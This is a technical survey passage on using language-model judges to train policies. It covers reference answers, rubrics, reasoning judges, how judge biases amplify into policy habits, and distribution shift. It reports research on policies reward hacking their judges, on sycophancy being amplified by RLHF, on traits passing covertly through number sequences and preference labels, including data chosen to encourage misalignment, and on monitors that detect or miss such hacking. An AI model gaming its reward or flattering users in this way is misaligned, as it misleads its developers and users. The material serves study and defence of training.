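With a reference answer, the judge only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem. Models do this well even where rule-based checkers fail. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) tested checkers on 168 answers such as equations, sets and matrices. A widely used rule-based checker agreed with human labels on 6% of them, a 4-billion-parameter model on 92%, and GPT-OSS-120B on 95%. Because 6% is far below the 50% expected from random guessing, it suggests that the test consists largely of the kinds of answers that rule-based checkers handle badly, so the gap on ordinary answers is surely smaller.

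In *RLLM*, a reference answer raised the accuracy of an untrained 32-billion-parameter judge by 16 points. After training, the judge was right 92% of the time with a reference and 81% without one. Yet the policies trained with the two judges performed about equally, averaging 43.2% and 43.4% on five mathematics competitions, up from 35.2%.

When there is no reference, a rubric can still tell the judge what to look for. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, rubrics written by a stronger judge raised an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with that stronger judge from 42 to 61, on a scale with a maximum of 100. The rubrics added only about 2 points for a judge already fine-tuned on the stronger judge's scores.

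The developer must also decide whether the judge reads the policy's reasoning trace or only the final response. Whitehouse and colleagues consider it an advantage for the judge to see the reasoning, because it can then catch errors that a check of the final answer would miss. They trained the policy with its long reasoning mode switched off so that the judge could read the whole answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* instead gives the judge only the summary at the end of the response when it grades reasoning models on factual questions.

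Developers have several reasons to hide the trace from the judge. Traces are long, and the judge has to process every token of every rollout. They also give the policy more room to sway the judge with confident argument, even though the user will see only the answer. And penalising a trace for what it reveals can teach the policy to leave out the revealing words while still doing what they described. Training still changes a hidden trace, since the update applies to every token in the rollout, but the judge no longer rewards the trace for looking good. However, a judge that sees only the answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

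### Training a judge to reason

A judge can also write an analysis before its verdict, but this does not always help an ordinary model. Wang and colleagues found that a brief explanation before the score cut the average spread of GPT-4o's scores from 0.103 to 0.039 on a 0-to-1 scale, because the explanation had committed the model to one line of argument. With Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the expected score from 72.7% to 79.3%. Neither model had been trained to reason about judgments. Several methods now provide that training.

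J1 trains a judge on pairs of answers where the better one is already known, so reinforcement learning can reward correct verdicts. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer in each pair is one that reached an incorrect result. For 17,000 user prompts, a model writes a distorted version of the prompt and answers it, and that answer serves as the worse response to the original. The judge reasons about each pair in both orders, and one version of the reward is given only if both verdicts are correct. A pointwise judge, which scores each answer separately, can learn from the same pairs if it is rewarded for scoring the better answer higher. The pairs need no human labels, but answers to distorted prompts are bad in a particular way, and learning to spot them may not prepare a judge to choose between two competent answers.

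*RLLM* applies this method to responses from the policy that the judge will later reward. The policy writes 16 solutions to each mathematics problem, GPT-OSS-120B marks each one right or wrong, and the judge earns a reward when its mark agrees. Training on 18,774 such examples raised a 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 70% to 81%, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the policy, stayed at 57%. Training a judge this way apparently requires a model that can already follow the solutions it is judging.

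Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Think-J*, begin with a small set of worked examples. From 10,000 labelled pairs they keep those that a judge got wrong at least once in three attempts, remove near-duplicates and check the labels, which leaves 707. DeepSeek-R1 writes the reasoning for these, and the judge learns to imitate it. Huang and colleagues then improve the judge by either of two methods:

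- In the offline method, a separate critic model receives a verdict and writes an argument for it. If the judge was right, the critic argues for the wrong verdict and supplies a negative example. If the judge was wrong, the critic argues for the right one and supplies a positive example. The judge then trains on the pairs with a mix of fine-tuning and DPO.
- In the online method, the judge trains with GRPO. It earns 1 for a correct verdict and loses 0.5 for a malformed one, and a further term depends on how far its stated strength of preference, from 1 to 3, lies from the label. The scale is short because the judge tended to drift toward extreme scores.

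The critic's arguments have the same weakness as other reconstructed reasoning, since the critic knows the verdict before it starts.

If a stronger judge's reasoning is available, a smaller judge can copy it directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* fine-tunes small judges on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning and scores, then applies GRPO with a reward that shrinks with the square of the error:

r = (81 − (predicted score − true score)²) / 81

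An error of one point gives a reward of 0.99, and an error of nine points gives zero. The GRPO stage mainly taught the judge to finish its output properly, which cut malformed replies from 5–10% to under 1%. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way reached 89.3 agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 86.0 for GRPO alone. Policies later learned to exploit even these reasoning judges.

Tied rewards also cause problems when training the judge itself. *REAL* (2026) reports that a squared-error reward on the judge's most likely score did no better than a simple right-or-wrong reward. An already good judge gave the same score in most of its attempts, so the rewards barely differed and training collapsed. *REAL* instead computes the reward from the judge's whole distribution over scores.

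Reasoning also takes more computing power. The best 8-billion-parameter judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per verdict, while its low-effort counterpart wrote 43. Serving the reasoning judges took 32 GPUs for about 120 hours, and training the policy used the same number of GPUs.

Rewarding a judge only for its verdict does not ensure that its reasoning supports that verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that writes its own rubric, compares two responses on each criterion and then names a winner. When they rewarded only the final choice, the accuracy of that choice rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of the judge's verdicts on single criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge was apparently picking a winner first and then making its verdicts on the criteria match.

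They therefore added a frozen model that sees one criterion at a time and never the final verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with it. They also gave the judge reference rubrics as guidance during training. With both changes, the judge reached 65.8% accuracy on single criteria and 76.7% on the final choice. The frozen model had learned from another language model's evaluations, but the accuracy figures are based on human feedback, so the judge did more than copy the frozen model.

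On subjective tasks, choosing the right criterion is often harder than applying it. A judge may carefully assess originality when the person who labelled the pair cared about factual accuracy. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the short explanations that people write alongside their preferences. A copy of the judge reads the explanation and predicts each next word of the judge's analysis, and the judge learns to match those predictions without seeing the explanation. The method skips the words where the explanation makes the copy most certain, to discourage the judge from memorising one phrasing. It beat verdict-only training by 2 to 9 points on the subjective categories tested and stayed competitive on objective ones.

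### Whether accurate judges make better trainers

All these methods aim at more accurate judges, on the assumption that accuracy makes a better training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a study from September 2026, tested that assumption. Its authors trained two small policies on medical and scientific questions with two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The default judge considered one rubric criterion at a time, wrote a critique and then answered true or false. The authors varied three parts of this protocol:

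- the verdict, which could be true or false or a rating from 0 to 10;
- the critique, which could come before the verdict, after it or not at all;
- the batching, with one call for each criterion or one call for the whole rubric.

They measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. To measure how much a judge separates the responses, they used the uniformity rate (the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward) and the tie rate (the average share of tied pairs in a group). A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 15 tied pairs out of 28, or 54%, but the policy can still learn from it because the rewards are not all the same.

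Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts in all eight settings and fewer uniform groups in seven. They also trained the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as judge. Yet GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate in all four of its settings when it gave ratings. This is the study's main evidence that a less accurate judge can train a better policy, but it is only suggestive, because 10 wins out of 16 could easily be luck. The accuracy measure also changes with the format, since a rating loses credit for every point of disagreement while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong.

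Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, and the advantage was largest with the small judge. The paper suggests that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. That would fit the results of Wang and colleagues, but it cannot explain why a critique after the verdict beat no critique. When a model writes from left to right, a later critique cannot affect an earlier verdict, so unless the judge reasons silently first, that difference must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance.

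The uniformity rate does not reliably predict the trained policy's performance either. When GPT-OSS-20B gave bare verdicts on one policy's medical answers, 38.8% of groups were uniform, against 6.2% when it wrote a critique first. The resulting policies scored 0.262 and 0.261 on one medical test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other, so losing the additional uniform groups evidently did no visible harm.

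Batching the whole rubric into one call made the judge less accurate in seven of eight settings and produced more uniform groups in all eight. For one policy on science questions, the small judge's uniformity rate rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The judge also became more lenient, mostly toward criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. Batched judging produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons, but the losses were mostly small, and a developer might accept them to make far fewer calls.

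The choice of judge mattered more consistently than the protocol. Across both verdict formats, using GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge produced a better policy than using Qwen2.5-3B in 15 of 16 matched comparisons. But GPT-OSS-20B is related to the evaluation judge, so part of that advantage may come from the two judges having similar preferences.

Other experiments also show that accuracy on a standard benchmark is a poor way to choose a training judge. *R-Align* (2026) compared two judges with similar benchmark results. The reward rose steadily under both, but one policy kept improving while the other's performance collapsed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench2, a common test for reward models, was negatively correlated with how much the policy improved. Accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted the improvement much better. In *RLLM*,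 training with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised the policy's average from 35.2% to 38.8%, even though the judge was right only 57% of the time.

A larger judge does not necessarily train a better policy. *QUBRIC* (2026) compared training judges while keeping the prompts, rubrics and starting policy fixed. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained policies about as well as a 235-billion-parameter one or a proprietary Claude Sonnet model. The larger open judge passed or failed every response in a group slightly less often. The Claude judge gave higher rewards to longer responses, and the policy trained with it reached the output limit more often.

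## How the judge's preferences pass into the policy

To see how a judge's taste for something like length becomes a policy's habit, write the judge's score as a sum:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b × z(y) + noise

Here q is the quality of answer y to prompt x by the developer's standard. z is 1 if the answer has some feature that doesn't affect quality, such as bold headings, and 0 otherwise. b is the bonus the judge gives for that feature. The bonus can reach the policy through the trajectories the judge lets into the training data, the preference pairs it labels, or the rewards it gives during reinforcement learning. The arithmetic differs, but in each case a modest bonus can make a feature that the policy used only occasionally appear in most of its answers.

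### Why a small preference grows

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Now divide the answers into those with the feature and those without, and suppose that quality is distributed the same way in both groups. When we take the ratio of the two groups' total probabilities, the quality terms and the rescaling cancel, which leaves

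new odds = old odds × exp(b/β)

Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers have bold headings, so the odds are 1 to 9. With β = 0.1 and a bonus of 0.5, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. The new odds are about 16.5 to 1, so 94% of answers have bold headings. The table gives the final share for other values, always starting from 10%.

| Bonus b | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
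| 0.05 | 11% | 15% | 23% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |

The size of the effect depends only on the ratio of b to β. A developer who lowers β so that the policy can learn more about quality therefore also strengthens the effect of the bonus. Training can even favor a worse answer because it has the feature. With β = 0.1, if an answer is worse by 0.3 but earns the bonus of 0.5, its probability relative to a better answer without the feature still rises by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.

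Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that does not assume equal quality. When the optimisation is weak, the share p of answers with a feature changes by roughly

p × (1 − p) × (mean reward with the feature − mean reward without it) / β

If the reference model almost never produces a feature, the feature's frequency hardly changes at first, because p is close to zero. Under stronger optimisation, a feature can become more common even if answers containing it score worse on average, because a few exceptionally high-scoring ones can dominate the exponential.

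Shapira and colleagues applied their theory to sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a policy write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, consistent with their theory.

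Filtering works the same way, with the acceptance rate in place of the exponential. If the judge accepts 90% of answers with the feature and 60% of equally good answers without it, each round of filtering multiplies the odds that an answer has the feature by 1.5. A feature present in 20% of answers rises to 27% after one round. If the developer trains on the accepted answers and lets the new policy write the next batch, the feature reaches 65.5% after five rounds. A single pass over a fixed teacher's output does not compound this way.

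*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) connects the two calculations. In its setup, someone picks one of K samples, with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains on the picks. In the limit of large K, t rounds give exactly the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1 even though the procedure has no explicit KL penalty. A small K slows the drift, because no sample can become more than K times as likely in one round. Mixing in original data each round bounds how far the model drifts. The proofs assume a model that can fit any distribution, and the experiments use toy data and small images, so the result is a better guide to the direction of drift in language models than to its speed.

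With preference pairs, the bonus biases the labels. Suppose a judge picks the answer with bold headings in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. Under DPO, those odds of 1.5 to 1 correspond to a reward difference of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. At the optimum with β = 0.1, the odds of bold headings grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a policy that used them in 10% of answers would use them in 87%. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, but judges can also have much stronger preferences. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in format. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time.

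Zhang and colleagues also found that a small amount of biased data can bias a reward model. Adding 0.7% of pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list raised the model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%. They then used four reward models to label answers for DPO. All four resulting policies used more bold text and lists than before, even the one whose reward model was trained on data with no bold text or lists. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward model to label. One online round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much bias as offline training on 60,000, and later rounds added more.

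GRPO divides each answer's distance from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation, so the size of the bonus is almost irrelevant. Take eight equally good answers, of which seven score 7 and one, with a livelier opening, scores 8. The mean is 7.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. If the eighth answer had scored 7.01, the advantages would be identical. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports an extreme case from recommender systems, in which, with 40 human raters and groups of eight, one rater's vote can produce the same advantage as a unanimous verdict, though the effect was usually less severe in training.

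Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed the division by the standard deviation. Their policy's length-corrected win rate on a general benchmark rose from 48.7% to 52.6%. The change made little difference in mathematics, where checked answers received rewards of 0 or 1. They attribute the contrast to noise, which the division magnifies when the answers in a group are nearly equal. The division also magnifies a judge's consistent preference for lively openings, which, unlike noise, does not average out.

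### Watching planted preferences take hold

It is hard to trace how a single preference passes from a judge into a policy, because real judges have many preferences at once and nobody can observe the true quality of an open-ended answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known preferences. Their environment, CHERRL, has two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the answer against a rubric. The other checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds that feature. The researchers train the policy, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO on the sum of the two scores, and also track the rubric score alone. The rubric score excludes the planted preference but still contains any biases the first judge has.

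They planted four preferences, one per run, on each of two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench. The rewarded features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed output format. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to earn the bonus, and the total reward kept climbing while the rubric score fell or levelled off. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the format on HealthBench, and the researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced those features there. This fits the p × (1 − p) term. If one answer in 10,000 contains a blessing, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight answers gives the policy a chance to learn that blessings are rewarded.

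They dated the start of hacking to the point where two signals crossed their thresholds together: the gap between the total reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well. The last column gives the best detector's estimate.

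| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Early odds ratio | Onset (step) | Estimated onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

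Features that accompanied good answers became common early in training, apparently because the policy picked them up while learning the task. Self-praise, which was initially more common in poor answers, took more than 450 steps to become common. Although there were only six runs, the ordering was close to perfect.

Once hacking had begun, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the fixed format. When the experimenters asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of trials and the others in 95% or more, so the policy may have been slow because the format was hard to write. A larger bonus did not speed up the rise from 20% to 30% prevalence, which took about 140 steps whether the bonus was 0.3 or 1.0. The KL formula predicts where the policy ends up but not how quickly it gets there, and GRPO's rescaling of the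 rewards may also have hidden much of the difference between the two bonuses.

Rewarding self-praise made the policy worse at following instructions. On an instruction-following test, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7% before training, 33.3% after training without a planted bonus, and 23.7% after training with a planted bonus for self-praise.

The best detector was an agent that read the training logs. It saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate rubric scores or any hint of the planted feature. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down the step at which it began to increase sharply. Its estimates of that step were off by 20 steps on average, and most of that error came from the format run, where the hacking began gradually. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed the hacking in three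 of the six runs, even when they could see the scores. A blessing in a single answer looks harmless, and is suspicious only when blessings become more common. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't measure the false alarm rate.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unintended case in the company's own products. It reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a language model gave these scores. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

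During training, creature words rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward did not apply. The policy's answers also went into later fine-tuning data, and OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, so the preference had spread from the online reward into the filtered data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out creature words, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress them.

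### Preferences that leave no visible trace

A developer who suspects that a model's output contains too many goblins can count them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a case that is harder to detect, in which a model's trait passes to another model through seemingly unrelated text. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeats the central experiment. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves a particular animal, such as owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. After a filter removes malformed or suggestive output, a student (the same model without the prompt) trains on 10,000 of the sequences. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the prompt. The experimenters then ask both students for their favourite animal.

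The effect reproduced strongly in Qwen2.5-7B, more weakly in Gemma3-4B and hardly at all in Ministral-8B. In the most striking case, where the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, the Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its completions, against 0.06% for the control. But when the favourite was elephants, dogs or tigers, the Qwen student named it less often than the control did. A simple classifier could barely distinguish the two teachers' numbers, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.50.

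Filters that check meaning do not reliably stop this transfer. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used rules and a GPT-4.1 judge to remove references to the trait, but still found transfer in all eight kinds of task tested. For summaries, though, a love of whales transferred almost every time and a love of giraffes never did. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found transfer through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The effect was strong for two of the five traits, weak for two and not measurable for one.

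Most of the positive results come from a teacher and student with the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen models, in both directions, and found no transfer. It attributes the effect to the student learning a steering vector, a direction in its internal activations that pushes its output toward the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models more systematically and concluded that transfer doesn't require the teacher and student to share initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. A shared base model therefore makes transfer more likely but isn't necessary.

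The role of the training method is also disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, and finds that the effect often disappears when the test prompts don't resemble the training prompts. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that transfer also occurs without LoRA.

In all these experiments the student copies the teacher's text. A judge can also pass on a trait through its choices, without writing anything that the policy copies. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had an unbiased Qwen2.5-7B write five number sequences per prompt. A second copy of the model, told that it loved cats, served as the judge. The preferred sequence was the one whose probability rose most when the judge had the cat prompt instead of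 a neutral one, and the rejected sequence was the one whose probability rose least or fell most. After DPO on these pairs, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points above the control's. With the labels swapped, it was 7.9 points below.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found the same kind of transfer through GRPO. Student models with 1 to 2 billion parameters wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a favourite animal scored each attempt by the probability it assigned to the text. To separate the trait from other effects of training, Kim and Choi paired each run with one whose judge favoured a different animal. Of 46 valid combinations of model, trait and type of text, 17 showed transfer at a 5% false-discovery rate. With syllables, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. The effects were small, typically changing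 the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several of the combinations that showed transfer, the animal the student chose did not measurably change. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

In both experiments on judges, the judge scores text by its probability, whereas most judges used in training write a verdict on its quality. Magistrali and colleagues made only preliminary attempts with judges that write verdicts, and those had clear limitations. The risk with an ordinary rubric judge is therefore uncertain, but it should be greatest when the policy and judge share a base model, as in self-rewarding training.

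Using a judge and a policy from different model families may not stop the judge's preferences from reaching the policy if someone selects the data to encourage a particular trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to choose 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs, aiming to encourage sycophancy or misalignment. DPO on those pairs strengthened the targeted trait in that model and in four unrelated ones.

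### Absorbing a preference and exploiting an error

A training curve doesn't show whether a policy has absorbed a judge's preference or is exploiting its error. One way to tell is to give the judge the information it lacked and have it score the answer again. A judge that gives higher scores to bold headings will still do so after checking every fact, so a policy that writes more of them has absorbed a preference. The judge that passed the museum list with the invented bronze mask would lower its score after seeing the catalogue, so a policy that invents masks is exploiting an error. By this test, the CHERRL policies absorbed a preference, since the second judge correctly detected the blessings it was rewarding. From the developer's point of view this was still reward hacking, because nobody wanted blessings. A more accurate judge would not have prevented it, though it would have helped with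 the invented mask.

When the judge applies the intended standard, the policy is meant to absorb its preferences. Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment both use a judge to train written principles into a policy. A bonus of 0.5 for admitting uncertainty can raise the rate of that habit from 10% to 94%, just as it can for bold headings. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for supervision by explicit rules, which could keep the biases of human raters out of a policy. However, a judge applies its unwritten preferences along with the written principles.

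A policy can also learn a cruder standard than the judge's. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. To discourage guessing, they made the judge strict. In one setting the threshold for accepting an answer was 98%, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic after giving it a 96% chance of being correct. The 750 training questions included 12 capitals of former states that Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama was tested on new questions about 187 former capitals it had known, and it refused to name 98% of them. It still knew most of those it refused, since it named 94% of them correctly when Yue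 and Vance blocked the words "I don't know".

To confirm the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those 12 answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen questions about former capitals with all 12 answers accepted, 85% with four rejected and 97% with all 12 rejected. The policy also applied a judge's preference more categorically than the judge did. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states, while the policy it trained refused 89% and 5% of the questions. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate were similar to those of a policy trained with random rejections, so neither would have alerted a developer.

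A judge's errors about single answers carry over to new questions much less than its errors about form. On training questions, judges rewarded wrong answers from the policy they had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The policy had memorised those answers one question at a time. When the grader rewarded long answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The habit of inventing artifacts probably carries over too, since a judge that never looks anything up makes the same mistake on every prompt.

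## Distribution shift between generator, judge and policy

A model's accuracy can change when the text differs from what it was tested on, a problem called distribution shift. It occurs at three points in this pipeline. A policy trained on a teacher's traces has to continue from its own steps when people use it. A judge that scored well on other models' answers has to grade a policy that changes with every update. Model-written training prompts also differ from users' tasks.

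### Learning from a teacher's traces

In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to predict each step of a trace from the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it drops a minus sign early on, it has to continue from an error that may never appear in the teacher's traces, so it is more likely to make another. This is called exposure bias.

The damage grows quickly with the length of the trace. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step until its first mistake, and every step after that is wrong too. It then averages about 0.5 wrong steps in a 10-step trace and 37 in a 100-step trace. If it always recovered at once, it would average 0.1 and 1. Lambert gives the general result from research on imitation learning. With an error rate of ε per step, the total loss over L steps can grow as fast as εL² if the learner has seen only positions the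 teacher reached. The loss grows no faster than εL if the learner practises in positions it reached itself and the teacher corrects it there. For language models this is more of an analogy, since one token can be slightly worse than another without being wrong.

Filtering can make exposure bias worse, because a filter that keeps only clean successes removes examples of recovery from errors. The filter for LiteCoder-Terminal favoured trajectories in which the agent changed its approach after an error, which should reduce this problem. But the generator made those errors, and a smaller policy will make different ones.

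### Judging a policy that keeps changing

Suppose a developer validates a judge on 1,000 answers. Of these, 500 are correct, and the judge accepts 470. Another 450 contain ordinary mistakes, and the judge rejects 430. The last 50 cite theorems that do not exist, and the judge, which never looks them up, accepts them all. It is right on 900 answers, an accuracy of 90%.

The policy starts with the same mix of answers. In each round it writes a batch, the developer keeps the answers the judge accepts, and the policy trains until it reproduces the kept mix. The judge doesn't change between rounds.

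| Rounds | Correct answers | Invented theorems | Judge accepts | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 54% | 90% |
| 1 | 87% | 9% | 91% | 85% |
| 10 | 84% | 16% | 95% | 79% |
| 20 | 74% | 26% | 96% | 70% |
| 40 | 46% | 54% | 97% | 43% |

The first round removes nearly all the ordinary mistakes, so the policy improves a great deal. The judge's accuracy falls anyway, because those mistakes were easy to reject and had raised its score. After that, answers with invented theorems slowly become more common, since the judge accepts all of them but only 94% of the correct answers. The acceptance rate keeps rising, as it does in reward hacking, so a developer who watches only that number will miss the problem.

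*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, from March 2026, tested whether it helps to train the judge on the policy's own answers. The researchers trained three copies of a 32-billion-parameter judge by the same method, varying only whose solutions each copy learned to grade. They then used each copy to train the same 1.7-billion-parameter policy, which had averaged 35.2% on five mathematics competitions before this training.

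| Judge learned to mark solutions from | Policy's average after training |
|---|---|
| The policy itself (Qwen3-1.7B) | 43.4% |
| A weaker model (Llama-3.1-8B) | 41.1% |
| A stronger model (Qwen3-8B) | 40.4% |
| No one (judge left untrained) | 41.9% |

Each of the three trained judges became more accurate on held-out answers from the model it had learned from, but the two that had learned from other models produced slightly worse policies than the untrained judge did. Whitehouse and colleagues note that the weaker model's solutions were the easiest to judge and the stronger model's the hardest. A judge's validation score therefore depends partly on which model's answers are in the validation set.

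The differences are small, and much of the matched judge's lead comes from one competition, HMMT 2024, where the policy scored 33.3% with the matched judge and 23.6% to 26.9% with the others. Without that competition, the matched judge's lead over the untrained judge shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.3, though it still leads the two mismatched judges by 1.3 points. The matched judge learned from answers the policy wrote before the policy's own training began, and then stayed fixed. The experiment therefore supports starting with a judge matched to the policy, but doesn't show what happens when the judge keeps learning.

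Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, studied models that criticise and then correct their own solutions. They first trained two 7-billion-parameter models over three rounds, each time on critiques of earlier solutions, and had each round's model criticise the solutions from every round. The third-round Qwen model's critiques were 32.5% accurate on second-round solutions but only 24.8% accurate on its own solutions. The DeepSeek model's critiques were 27.8% and 20.1% accurate, respectively.

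Part of this drop probably occurred because the later solutions were harder for any critic to criticise, since the first-round critics also did worst on third-round solutions. But the second-round Qwen critic also did better on first-round solutions (31.5%) than on its own (26.2%), as one would expect if critics are best at the kind of solution they learned from.

Bao and colleagues then trained a model jointly to solve problems, criticise solutions and correct them. A solution is rewarded if its answer matches the known one. A critique is rewarded by the share of later corrections that reach the right answer, so fluency alone earns nothing. Test accuracy rose and then levelled off when the model wrote new solutions throughout training, but rose and then fell when it criticised a fixed set. However, the fixed set also gave the model no practice at finding new solutions, so the mismatch between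 critic and solver may explain only part of the decline.

### Synthetic prompts and real tasks

A developer can match the judge to the policy and still train on the wrong tasks. Prompt writers favour questions whose answers are easy to check, and a policy can learn shortcuts that only such questions allow. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let a model work backwards from a list of options, which users rarely supply. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a problem that the model Qwen3-235B solved this way when given ten options. Without them, it made a false assumption and got the problem wrong. On mathematics and engineering questions whose answers are objects such as equations or matrices, removing the options lowered its score from 69.3% to 55.6%, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 69.1% to 62.9%. Some drop is natural because the models can no longer guess from a list.

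The same researchers also generated three sets of training questions on the same subjects, with answers that were mathematical objects in one set, numbers in another and multiple-choice options in the third. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each set. On two competitions with numerical answers, the model trained on multiple choice scored 17.7% and 19.8%, while the one trained on mathematical objects scored 22.7% and 24.0%. Neither model had been trained on numerical answers. Adding multiple-choice questions to a mixture of the other two sets lowered the overall average from 29.9 to 28.4. Training on mathematical objects, the harder format, transferred better, perhaps because it left less room for shortcuts.

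These are all exam questions, so they probably understate how different real work is. A user may ask for a museum exhibit without saying how many artifacts it needs, or change the theme halfway through. Training the judge on the policy's latest answers won't prepare it for such requests if those answers all come from the same synthetic prompts.

### A teacher that grades the student's own attempts

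On-policy distillation is aimed at exposure bias. The policy, usually called the student in this setting, writes its own rollout. The teacher writes nothing, but assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point the student reached. The student then minimises

sum over tokens of KL(student's next-token distribution ‖ teacher's next-token distribution)

As Lambert explains, recent implementations estimate this from the token the student actually wrote, which gets the advantage

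Aₜ = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

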